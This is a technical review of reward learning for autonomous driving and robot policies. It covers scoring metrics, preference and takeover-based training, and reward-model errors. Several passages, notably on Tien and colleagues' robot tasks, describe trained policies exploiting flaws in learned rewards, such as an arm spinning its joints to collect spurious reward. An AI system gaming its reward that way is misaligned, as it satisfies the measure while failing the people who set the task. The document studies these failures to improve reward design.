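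The weighted sum can also increase the penalty for caution. Suppose three well-separated paths are rated 10, 9 and 5, and the second lost its point for needless braking. Under standard RFS, a plan that follows the braking path loses 1 point, a fifth of the 5 points lost by following the worst path. With the weights that Lu and colleagues use in DIAL, following the three paths exactly scores about 5.1, 3.4 and 0.6. The braking plan now loses 1.7 points and the worst plan 4.5, so the penalty for needless braking rises from 20 to 38 per cent of the penalty for the worst plan. If the braking was justified, the weighted sum enlarges a penalty that the plan should not have received.

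### Higher scores and safer driving

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135 on the hidden test, the highest score among published methods. DriveMA-4B was next with 8.079, followed by a combination of NTR models with 8.046 and RAP with 8.043. Poutine's 7.986 from 2025 was still in fifth place. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86 without reinforcement learning.

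Like Poutine, the leading system gets little of its score from training on RFS. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, an existing model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and trained only a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. On 358 rated scenes held back from training, the controller raised RFS from 8.236 to 8.303, whereas fine-tuning the planner on RFS lowered it to 8.191.

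These results are not directly comparable with the recorded drives' score of 8.13 on the validation scenes, because the hidden test uses different scenes and the recordings include both human and automated driving. A recorded drive can also lose points just for lying outside the three trust regions, so 8.13 does not measure how well a good driver drives.

It is still unknown whether a higher RFS means safer driving. To validate the score, Xu and colleagues showed that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model more rare-event training, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. RFS therefore rises with changes that ought to help, but all the tests were open-loop, because realistic simulation of the cameras would have taken too many resources. There seems to be no comparison of RFS with closed-loop results like the one done for EPDMS.

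Seo and Joa ran closed-loop tests in a simulator called Alpasim. Their controller passed 262 of 300 scenes, compared with 252 for the unchanged model, and at-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. But that version of the controller had learned from distances to recorded drives in the simulator, so its success isn't evidence about RFS.

Another result from the same experiment is a reason for caution about open-loop scores in general. Removing the written reasoning altogether brought the plans 3.3 per cent closer to the recorded drives in the open-loop test, but in the closed loop it reduced passed scenes from 252 to 243 and increased at-fault collisions from 13 to 21. Some of that difference may be chance, since each scene was run only once. A direct test of RFS would run many of the ranked policies in a closed loop and check whether those with higher scores have fewer crashes and less needless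 braking.

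## Training driving policies on comparisons, reasons and takeovers

Experiments that train a policy on people's judgements can show whether those judgements make driving safer only if the researchers measure safety separately from the learned reward. A higher reward shows only that the policy has moved closer to what people preferred, which could include leaving small gaps between cars.

### Cautious and aggressive lane changes

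In an early experiment with comparisons, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one policy for people who like cautious lane changes and another for people who like aggressive ones (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*). They started with a policy that had learned to change lanes in a traffic simulator from a hand-written reward, which included a penalty of 10 for a collision. People who liked one style or the other watched pairs of clips of this policy and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. The researchers collected 6,000 sets of clips and fitted a small neural network to the choices, then used its output in place of the hand-written reward for the rest of the training.

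The two policies took on the aggressive and cautious styles. Labelers who favoured aggressive driving had mostly preferred lane changes less than 40 metres behind the vehicle in front, and cautious labelers a longer distance. On a road blocked by a parked vehicle, the aggressive policy made 49.1 per cent more lane changes within 40 metres than the original policy, and the cautious policy made 6.7 per cent more beyond 40 metres.

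Wang and colleagues report no collision rates, and the distance alone doesn't measure danger. Assuming a one-second response and firm braking, as in the van example, a car stops within 20 metres at 40 km/h but needs 46 metres at 70 km/h, the speed limit on the simulated road.

People also tended not to label clips that showed abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the learned reward had few examples of the events that the old collision penalty covered. This may have done less harm because a separate car-following program helped to prevent collisions with the vehicle in front, and because the second round of training adjusted only the last two layers of the policy. Without a crash count, nobody can tell whether these two features were enough to prevent crashes.

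### A reward for driving like an aggressive driver

TrajHF, a much larger system, also trains a policy towards an aggressive style. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning from human feedback, but its reward measures how close a plan comes to what a human driver did, rather than coming from a model fitted to comparisons.

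To choose which drives to use, Li Auto sorted takeovers by human drivers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". It used these to identify the kinds of scene where driving style matters, such as overtaking via the opposite lane. It then used rules to find the moments when the driver began to change speed or direction, and inspectors checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, 3,835 of them for training.

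The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a path in ten steps, guided by the front cameras, a laser scanner and the car's recent motion. It proposes eight four-second paths for each scene. The reward for a path is

R = −0.5 · (average error) − 0.5 · (error at the end)

where both errors measure the distance from the recorded drive. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

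This reward can penalise waiting more than passing too close. The error measure is the smooth L1 loss, which is usually half the squared distance up to 1 metre and the distance minus 0.5 beyond that. Suppose the recorded driver overtook a cyclist and finished 40 metres down the road. A path that stays behind the cyclist and finishes at 20 metres has an error of 19.5 at the end. A path that copies the overtaking manoeuvre but passes half a metre closer to the cyclist has an error of only 0.125, although it might hit the handlebars. If overtaking wasn't worth the risk, the large penalty for waiting is wrong. This could happen fairly often in a dataset built by deliberately selecting aggressive drives.

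Li and colleagues recognise that distance is a poor measure of style, because a path can be faster or slower than the recorded drive and still overtake. They therefore used human comparisons in the final test, but not in the reward. Five professional annotators saw pairs of paths for 199 scenes, without knowing which model had produced each path, and chose the one that better fitted the required style. They judged TrajHF's path better than or equal to the original policy's in 75.2 per cent of cases, compared with 65.3 per cent for a policy trained on the same clips by imitation alone.

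These percentages include ties as successes, so we can't tell from them how often the annotators preferred TrajHF, only that the original policy won about a quarter of the comparisons. The annotators judged style rather than safety, and the researchers had picked scenes in which the original policy's style was clearly wrong, which favours any policy that moved towards the aggressive drives.

One published example resembles the street with the van. Pedestrians or cyclists and a parked vehicle are ahead of the car, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original policy stays behind them, while the trained one moves into the oncoming lane to pass. Li and colleagues call this more efficient. Whether passing was right depends on how much room the oncoming vehicle left, which the reward doesn't measure.

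Li and colleagues report no collision rate for the policy after training it to drive aggressively. They cite TrajHF's high score of 93.95 on the first version of NAVSIM as evidence that it respects safety constraints, but that score comes from a separate test of a model that was not pretrained on Li Auto's data. In that test, the model made 100 proposals per scene and filtered out unsuitable ones. The score does not measure how the aggressive policy drives.

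Training also made the proposals less varied. On aggressive test drives, the average proposal came 25 per cent closer to the human's path, but the best proposal in each scene ended up 13 per cent further away, and a measure of variety fell by 29 per cent. If the policy stops proposing the cautious path, a safety check that chooses among its proposals can't choose it. The loss of variety seems avoidable. TrajHF's training includes a term that keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour. When that term was made 100 times stronger, variety stayed at its original level and the average proposal kept 85 per cent of its improvement.

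### Letting the reason set the label

Kazantzidis and colleagues measured safety by counting how often a car in a racing game touched the grass, potholes or other cars. They did not use the reward model for these counts.

The method, DROPJ, first trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the game will show after each action, on 600 recorded drives. A person then drives inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately getting into dangerous situations so that the recordings include unsafe driving. The same person compares 500 pairs of short clips from these drives, and a reward model is trained on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry method. The car drives by testing random sequences of actions in the world model, starting the one with the highest predicted reward, and planning again soon after.

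Each reason has a weight w, which the researchers set between 0.5 and 1. With w taken from the most severe reason that applies to either clip, the label is

- w if the labeler prefers the first clip
- 0.5 if the labeler considers them equal
- 1 − w if the labeler prefers the second clip

In one pair from the study, the car on the left drives over a pothole and hits another car, while the car on the right stays safely on the road. The labeler picks the right-hand clip and gives the other car as the reason. If collisions with cars have a weight of 1, the label is 0, and training keeps widening the gap between the two clips' scores. At a weight of 0.98, the label would be 0.02 and the best-fitting gap would be ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. The gap is 1.1 at 0.75, the usual weight for ordinary reasons such as covering more of the track.

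Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that reward models trained on such labels prioritise safety. The proof measures each pair's influence on the model during training by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. When the model is undecided and predicts 0.5, this difference is 0.5 for a safety pair with a label of 1 and 0.25 for an ordinary pair with a label of 0.75. Safety pairs therefore have more influence while the model is unsure, but this doesn't guarantee that the car will drive safely, which also depends on the clips and the world model.

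In the game where grass was the only hazard, the results fitted the theory. Training with DROPJ led to significantly less driving on grass than training on the same kind of comparisons without reasons (p = 0.02), but also to a lower game score (p = 0.006), with ten test drives for each method. The DROPJ car slowed down for bends where cars trained with the other methods often slid off the track. Giving a reason raised the average time per answer only from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

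The same caution could be excessive on unfamiliar tracks. When the researchers narrowed the road, the car tried to stay off the grass even where it barely fitted. In very sharp bends, it usually kept to the road even if it had to stop. A player might choose to clip the grass there to keep going, but in the labels, any contact with grass ranked below any safe but slow drive.

### Small changes in the weights

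The researchers then added potholes and other cars and raised the number of comparisons to 1,500. With all the weights at 1, the car had a fairly even mix of faults. When they lowered the weights for potholes and cars to 0.98, the car almost stopped driving on grass but made more contact with potholes and other cars. This small change matters because training widens the gap without limit when the weight is 1 but aims for a gap of 3.9 when it is 0.98, so the grass pairs count for more.

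Changing one weight also affected behaviour covered by another. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered only the weight for other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

Labelers disliked near misses, clips that ended with the car heading for an obstacle it had not yet reached. Because nothing had gone wrong yet, these choices counted as ordinary preferences rather than safety ones. Giving ordinary reasons a low weight therefore also weakened the warnings about danger just after the clip, so the researchers kept that weight at 1 in the version with other cars. A developer who wants the car to avoid near misses could make them a separate safety reason.

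### When the labeler names the wrong cause

If a labeler picks the right clip for the wrong reason, the label still favours that clip, but its strength can change. Suppose collisions with cars have a weight of 1, potholes 0.95 and ordinary reasons 0.75. If the labeler in the earlier example notices only the pothole, the label becomes 0.05 instead of 0 and the target gap is 2.9. If the labeler gives no safety reason, the label becomes 0.25 and the target gap falls to 1.1, so the crash is penalised no more than slow driving would be.

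The opposite mistake can create a false penalty. Suppose one car slows down near a parked van, another drives past at full speed, and the labeler prefers the faster car. An ordinary preference gives a label of 0.75. But if the labeler thinks the slow car could have been hit from behind and gives collision risk as the reason, the label becomes 1, and the reward model learns to penalise slowing as heavily as a crash.

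Even a correct reason is of limited help, because the reward model receives the label without the named cause. It still has to work out from other pairs whether the cause was the grass, the pothole or the other car, so causal confusion can still occur. When the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, the car still drove well, but it drove much worse when they changed both. They think the model had learned to recognise safe ground by its colour.

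The study also tests other kinds of labeling error in the game where grass is the only hazard. When the researchers corrupted 60 per cent of the answers on pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Wrong answers on pairs with an unsafe clip did far more damage. The training was robust to some extent when up to 10 per cent of these answers were wrong, but the car drove badly when the share was above 15 per cent. The tests don't include a labeler who mistakes one hazard for another, so the effect of that error is unknown.

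A second labeler judged the same 600 pairs, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on one person. The two labelers disagreed on 2 per cent of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of the others. These figures exclude 210 pairs that at least one of them skipped, often because the case was debatable or the world model had produced a distorted image.

The car trained on the second labeler's answers never touched the grass in its tests and scored about as well as the first labeler's car, but it drove close to the edge slightly more often. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest this was because the second labeler treated borderline clips as mostly safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them.

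### Reasons and scores written by a model

Collecting reasons from people still takes hours of their time, and some developers have turned to models instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a reward model that writes an explanation of a path before scoring it. The carmaker Xiaomi and Tsinghua University developed it together, and they report no human labelers. The labels came from these sources:

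- The rules of NAVSIM's first version scored collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort.
- Another rule checked whether the path ended close enough, sideways, to the recorded drive. This was meant to measure whether the car had followed its navigation command.
- Qwen3.5, an openly available vision-language model, judged whether the path ran a red light or crossed a solid line, and wrote the explanations.

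DriveReward learns to imitate rules and another model rather than people's sense of risk. The recorded drive is therefore the closest thing to a human judgement.

This avoids the inconsistency of labelers but keeps the faults of the rules. NAVSIM's first version combines its sub-scores as

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

with the same abbreviations as in EPDMS, and C for comfort. Under the same assumptions as before, the careful pass in the van example scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.79, and the fast pass still scores 1. A perfect copy of these scores would therefore rank the fast pass first.

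DriveReward is also limited to the front camera's view, which doesn't directly show a lorry closing in from behind at a motorway merge.

On 5,000 test samples, the reward model was right about collisions 80.6 per cent of the time and about the drivable area 81.2 per cent. Both judgements multiply the total score, so a mistake can reduce a good path's reward to zero or give a dangerous path a high one. Its judgements on traffic law were 97.6 per cent accurate, but this figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5, and violations were rare in the data. The written explanations improved accuracy on collisions, as a version that Chen and colleagues trained without them was right only 71.3 per cent of the time.

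### What DriveReward added in a closed loop

To test the scores as a reward, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to drive by imitation on Bench2Drive data. They then continued training it with three different rewards.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
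| Reward predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Reward calculated by the rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark whose driving score is a check independent of the reward model. DriveReward raised the score from 40.2 to 51.4, about three-quarters of the gain achieved with the rules it imitates. This is encouraging because DriveReward was trained on recordings of real streets, without any data from the simulator. DriveReward could be useful where a developer lacks the maps and object positions that the rules need.

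But the policy still failed on almost four out of five routes, and the results don't list collisions separately. Comfort fell by more than half. Errors in the reward model probably didn't cause this, since comfort fell even further with the rules themselves. The comfort rule gives nearly every path in the dataset the full score, so it does little to encourage smooth driving.

Another test suggests that DriveReward is poor at distinguishing between plans for the same scene. A strong driving policy generated four plans per scene, and always picking the best one would have raised its average score from 90.3 to 93.0. Picking the plan that DriveReward rated highest raised it only to 90.5. GRPO depends on comparing plans for the same scene. It can still learn from a weak signal, but only if the reward model's errors vary enough to partly cancel over thousands of scenes.

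### Which moment to blame

A takeover provides a judgement from someone in the car, who can see behind it and feel how it moves. But the driver may take over seconds after the mistake, or when there was no mistake, a problem that doesn't arise with clips.

In an early approach from 2018, Kendall and colleagues rewarded a car for the distance it drove without an intervention. This left the learner, rather than a person, to work out which action was at fault. A parked car gets no reward, so the learner can't do well by staying still to avoid takeovers. A takeover lowers the return for every action before it, because the car loses the reward for the distance it might have driven afterwards.

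The loss is largest for the last actions before the takeover. Suppose a car earns the same reward in each tenth of a second until a takeover ends the drive, and training discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step. At n steps before the takeover, the car's expected future reward is lower by a fraction 0.99ⁿ than if it drove on indefinitely. The reduction is 90 per cent one second before the takeover and 74 per cent three seconds before. If the car entered a narrow street too fast and then braked correctly two seconds later, just before the driver took over, the braking would be penalised more than the speeding.

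A learner can correct for this by estimating how well drives usually go from each situation. Braking then counts as good if it leads to fewer takeovers than other actions in the same situation. But the estimate requires many drives through similar dangerous situations, which people supervising a real car try to prevent.

### Extending one takeover into the next moments

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to make each takeover more useful for training. They show the supervisor where the car is heading, so that she can step in before it makes a mistake, and they apply her correction to situations the car would have reached if she had not taken over.

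In their driving simulator, the method works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of acceleration.
2. A program predicts the car's path for the next ten steps, or one second, as if it repeated that action throughout. The supervisor sees this path as a line of dots.
3. If the dots lead to a crash or off the road, she takes over for the next ten steps.
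4. The learner stores her actions as examples to imitate.
5. It also takes the first L predicted positions and records, for each, that her action at the takeover was better than the car's.

The last step turns one takeover into several comparisons. No reward model is involved. The policy learns directly from the comparisons by minimising

−ln σ(β · [ln π(her action) − ln π(the car's action)])

Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action in that situation, σ is the function the Bradley-Terry formula uses to convert a gap into a probability, and β is 0.1. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.1 to braking, as she did, and 0.6 to keeping speed, its own choice. The bracket is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and the loss is 0.79. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.61. A second term rewards the policy for imitating the actions she took while in control.

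L must be large enough for the policy to learn about the dangerous situations that the takeover prevented, but if it is too large, the learner applies the human's action in places where she would have done something else.

A car is driving at 40 km/h straight towards a van parked 20 metres ahead. It needs to shift 2 metres sideways, so the supervisor steers gently, with a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s², which is just enough. If the car had continued straight for 0.4 seconds, it would have needed 2.0 m/s². After a full second, it would have needed 6.2 m/s², and braking hard might have been wiser. Her gentle steering would still be better than driving straight on after 0.4 seconds, but after a second it wouldn't prevent the crash. A learner that treated it as the right action at that point would be learning from a wrong label.

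### The theorem and the best horizon

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the policy can be than the human supervisor. If J is the expected total of the true reward, then

J(human) − J(policy) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The three terms are different kinds of error:

- δ_dist is the difference between the situations the policy meets and those in the comparison data. A longer L should reduce it, because the data then cover more of the places where the car tends to go.
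- δ_pref is the difference between the recorded comparisons and those that would result from asking the human in each predicted situation. It grows with L, as the van example shows.
- ε is the error left over because training hasn't fitted the comparisons as well as the human's own policy would.

The O means that the bound holds only up to a constant factor, so it shows why L should be neither very short nor very long but can't be used to calculate L. The bound also assumes that β is small and that the differences between actions in value and log-probability are bounded.

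In experiments with a simulated supervisor, L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, worked best for driving. Success rates rose as L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at longer horizons. At L = 4, the method succeeded in 81 per cent of test drives after 10,000 steps of training. The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| What the policy learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
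| Comparisons and the supervisor's own actions | 81% |
| The supervisor's own actions only | 42% |
| Copied actions in the predicted situations, as examples to imitate | 36% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

Training the policy to imitate the copied actions worked poorly. They became useful when training compared them with the car's own action, probably because a rough correction can be better than the original mistake without being the right action. But training on comparisons alone left the policy almost unable to drive, since comparisons mostly show what to avoid.

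After 12 minutes of training with real people as supervisors, the policy reached its destination in 76 per cent of test drives, compared with 46 per cent for the next-best method. The supervisors were in control for 29 per cent of the training steps, compared with 49 per cent for that method. A human driver succeeded in 95 per cent of drives. Cai and colleagues ran these tests on new roads without a supervisor, so the success rate is measured independently of the training labels. But their comparison with other methods doesn't separate crashes from other failures, and all the experiments were in simulation.

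### Late and needless takeovers

The method covers only the time from the takeover onwards, so it doesn't find earlier mistakes. It depends on the supervisor acting in time, which the predicted path is meant to help her do. On a real road, a one-second prediction may be too short for this. At 40 km/h, the car covers 11 metres in that second, and a driver who needs a second to respond would take over only when the car had reached the end of the predicted path.

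By the time the driver takes over, the car may already be reacting. Suppose it notices a pedestrian late and begins to brake gently, and the driver takes over and brakes harder. The comparisons then mark gentle braking as the worse action, but the learner receives no comparison for the previous second, when the car should have slowed down and didn't. Schwager and colleagues describe a remedy that marks a short period before the takeover as bad. This would cover the missed second but might also penalise good driving in that period.

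Predicted paths can cause needless takeovers. For use outside a simulator, Cai and colleagues suggest a simple prediction that treats all other road users as stationary. It would count a cyclist who will have crossed the road in half a second as an obstacle, and would miss the danger from a pedestrian about to step out. In the simulator, switching to this prediction lowered the success rate only from 81 to 78 per cent, but traffic there may be easier to predict than people on a city street.

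Each needless takeover would do more harm than under plain imitation, because the method copies the error into L predicted situations. If the supervisor brakes for a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement, the learner records four comparisons against keeping speed, as well as up to a second of braking to imitate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it measures the policy's error against the human, so a policy that brakes as needlessly as its supervisor counts as having no error. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert always knows the best action, and they don't test what happens when the expert is wrong.

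Their simulated supervisor also shows how a takeover can penalise caution. It took control if the car's predicted path led to a crash or off the road, or if its average speed was too low. The learner treated both kinds of takeover as evidence that the car's action was the worse one. If the car had slowed down for a hidden pedestrian, a takeover for low speed would teach it not to slow down.

Li Auto's practice of sorting takeovers into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative" could help here. Drivers could also give their reason after each takeover, as the labelers in the racing game did. Takeovers prompted by danger could then lower a safety reward, while those prompted by delay could affect a separate progress reward. This still relies on the driver being right about the danger, and checking that requires a recording of what the car was about to do and a simulation of what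 would have followed.

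## Reward-model error in simulated and physical robots

In a simulated robot task, unlike on the road, the researcher knows the true reward, uses it to label the training examples and hides it from the learner. A policy trained on the learned reward can then be scored on both rewards, and a large gap between the scores reveals errors that a test on held-back comparisons can miss. If a program computes the labels from the true reward, any error in the learned reward comes from the rule the model learned, not from labelers' misjudgements. Training may make the error worse by pushing the policy into unfamiliar situations.

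### Accurate rewards and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The preferences were synthetic. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then mixed in random actions at six rates, from 0% to 100%, to vary the quality of the recordings. A program compared every pair of recordings and preferred the one with the higher true return. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, but they came from only 324 recordings. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a small neural network to predict reward from the comparisons, then trained a policy on that learned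 reward for a million steps.

In each pair of figures below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a reference policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
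| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. Training found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

The accuracy figures are inflated because many test pairs were easy to rank. If the 60 test recordings were spread evenly over the six rates of random action, about 85 per cent of the pairs contained recordings with different rates, and the better recording in such a pair is usually obvious. A model can rank these pairs correctly even if it has learned the task only roughly.

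In Itch Scratching, the learned reward correctly ranked scratching above random flailing. But it gave too much weight to the movement of two of the arm's joints, so the trained policy turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch without scratching it. In most Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. As in the motorway merge example, two rules fitted the training data but gave different rewards in other situations.

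### Irrelevant inputs, more data and imperfect labels

In Reacher, the reward model's inputs included the speeds of the joints, which have no effect on the true reward. Speed happened to be slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The policy learned to spin the arm very fast, which turned that small weight into a large reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy greatly. Doing the same in Feeding didn't help, because the main error there involved an input that did matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

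More data helped only in some tasks. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6 to 44 and then 60 per cent, but in Itch Scratching it never passed 2 per cent. In Reacher, accuracy on unseen pairs was higher with the largest set than with the smallest, yet the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. But for a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on speed, the reward learned from the largest set scored the better policy higher.

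Larger networks didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the situations the policy reached. Adding an input for whether the robot had just performed a scratch helped more. A scratch combines contact, movement and limited force, and the network had not learned to combine them. This suggests that a driving reward model may need measured quantities, such as time to collision, as inputs.

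Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect labelers. One made random mistakes on about 3 per cent of pairs, mostly close ones. Another skipped any pair in which both recordings were bad. In both cases, the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. The second case resembles the lane-changing experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people tended not to label clips that showed possible collisions.

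Missing information did even more damage. In a separate Feeding test, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model's input included everything relevant, but only 4 per cent when the input left out the food, because the spoon reached the mouth after spilling the food on the way. DriveReward could fail in the same way because it relies on a front-camera view.

### Drift penalties, fresh labels and uncertainty

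Reward-model errors may appear when a policy leaves familiar situations, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising it for leaving. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings and used it to estimate the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four multiples they tried helped, and the policy appeared to exploit errors in the classifier as well. They didn't update the classifier as the policy changed, which may have made the classifier easier to exploit.

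Another remedy is to label the policy's own behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The policy still did poorly, even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. They call this a preliminary test, so it doesn't rule out repeated labelling, but it shows that fresh, correct labels are not always enough.

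A reward model could also estimate its own uncertainty, so that people can label the recordings that would reduce that uncertainty most. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this on Confusing Minigrid, six small grid-world tasks they designed to mislead a reward model. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal stops there, so still water accompanies success, and a model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour in training but not in the final test.

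Their method, IMPEC, keeps a range of plausible weights for the reward model instead of a single set. It selects the recording whose rank would narrow this range the most, then collects comparisons until it has found that recording's place in a ranked list. That place implies how the recording compares with all the others in the list, so a few comparisons yield many labels.

| Task | Average true return, standard method | Average true return, IMPEC |
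|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava with a changing goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The improvements on the first four tasks are large, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence, from only five runs per task, as not particularly strong. The use of uncertainty alone doesn't seem to explain the improvements, because a method that used it to choose single pairs, without building a ranked list, averaged lower than the standard method on four of the six tasks.

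The ranked list also makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in the answers low and acknowledge this weakness. IMPEC also chooses from existing recordings, so it can't include a motorway merge in its questions if none of them shows one.

### How models misjudge real robots

Many robot developers now use a vision-language model to score a robot's attempt from a video and the instruction, and use that score as the reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes from real robots of 14 types. People had checked the correct score for each episode, on a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points.

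Accuracy varied widely between robots, scenes and camera views. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average error of 0.81 points overall, but 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B's error rose to 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A model's average error over many robots is therefore a poor guide to its error on a particular one. Similarly, a driving reward model's average error may be a poor guide to its error in a new city or with a different camera.

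*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests a simpler judgement, whether a robot succeeded at its task. It covers 13 models and 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of which used real robots. Models are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, though newer models may do better.

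The models judged some failures to be successes and some successes to be failures. Gemini 3 Flash judged 18 of 30 staged kitchen failures to be successes in one run and 13 in another. RoboReward 8B judged all 30 to be successes. In another set, RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect failures, judged 28 of 30 successful attempts to be failures. Its published accuracy of 80.6 per cent came from a test in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well.

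Models did worst when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully in place. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. In one camera view, grapes seemed to be in the robot's gripper, but two other views showed them on the table. The model had all three views and still classified the attempt as a success. Close passes in traffic could be similarly hard to judge, because the gap between a wing mirror and a cyclist may take up only a few pixels.

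Cropping the video to the part that shows the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. This corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Training models specifically to assign rewards didn't transfer well. RoboReward 8B had a much lower error than the general model it was built from on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but did worse on FailBench, scoring 0.62 against the general model's 0.68. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five such models with the ones they were built from, and all five did worse, although two of the differences were negligible.

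The wording of the instruction can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, reworded instructions for 2,390 real-robot trajectories without changing their meaning. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61 per cent of the trajectories both a failing and a passing score, depending on the wording. The figure was 30 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent for RoboReward 4B. RoboReward may have had an advantage, because the trajectories came from its developers' benchmark. For driving, this finding matters most for reward models that read rules or navigation commands as text.

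A stricter threshold is a simple way to reduce the number of failures that a reward model scores as successes. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced such errors on 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand. But a stricter threshold can also reject real successes, so that successful attempts are penalised.

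### When accuracy does predict performance

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Lee and colleagues compared reward models from several stages of training, ranging from poor to good, whereas nearly all of Tien and colleagues' models were accurate. Lee and colleagues' policies had also learned from demonstrations first, and further training changed only the random noise they started from, which probably limited how far they could drift. Accuracy on held-back data may therefore help to reject bad reward models without showing that an accurate one is safe to train on.

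Lee and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm with three rewards. When people judged success, the arm's success rate rose from 5 to 75 per cent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 90 per cent at opening a drawer. The final rates on these tasks were 50 and 80 per cent with rewards from RoboReward 8B, and 10 and 45 per cent with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80 and 90 per cent is two trials.

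Training can work with an imperfect judge if the errors are random. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the judge is right 77 per cent of the time about successes and failures alike. It will reward about 8 successes and 21 failures. Most rewards go to failures, but a success is more than three times as likely as a failure to be rewarded, so training favours success.

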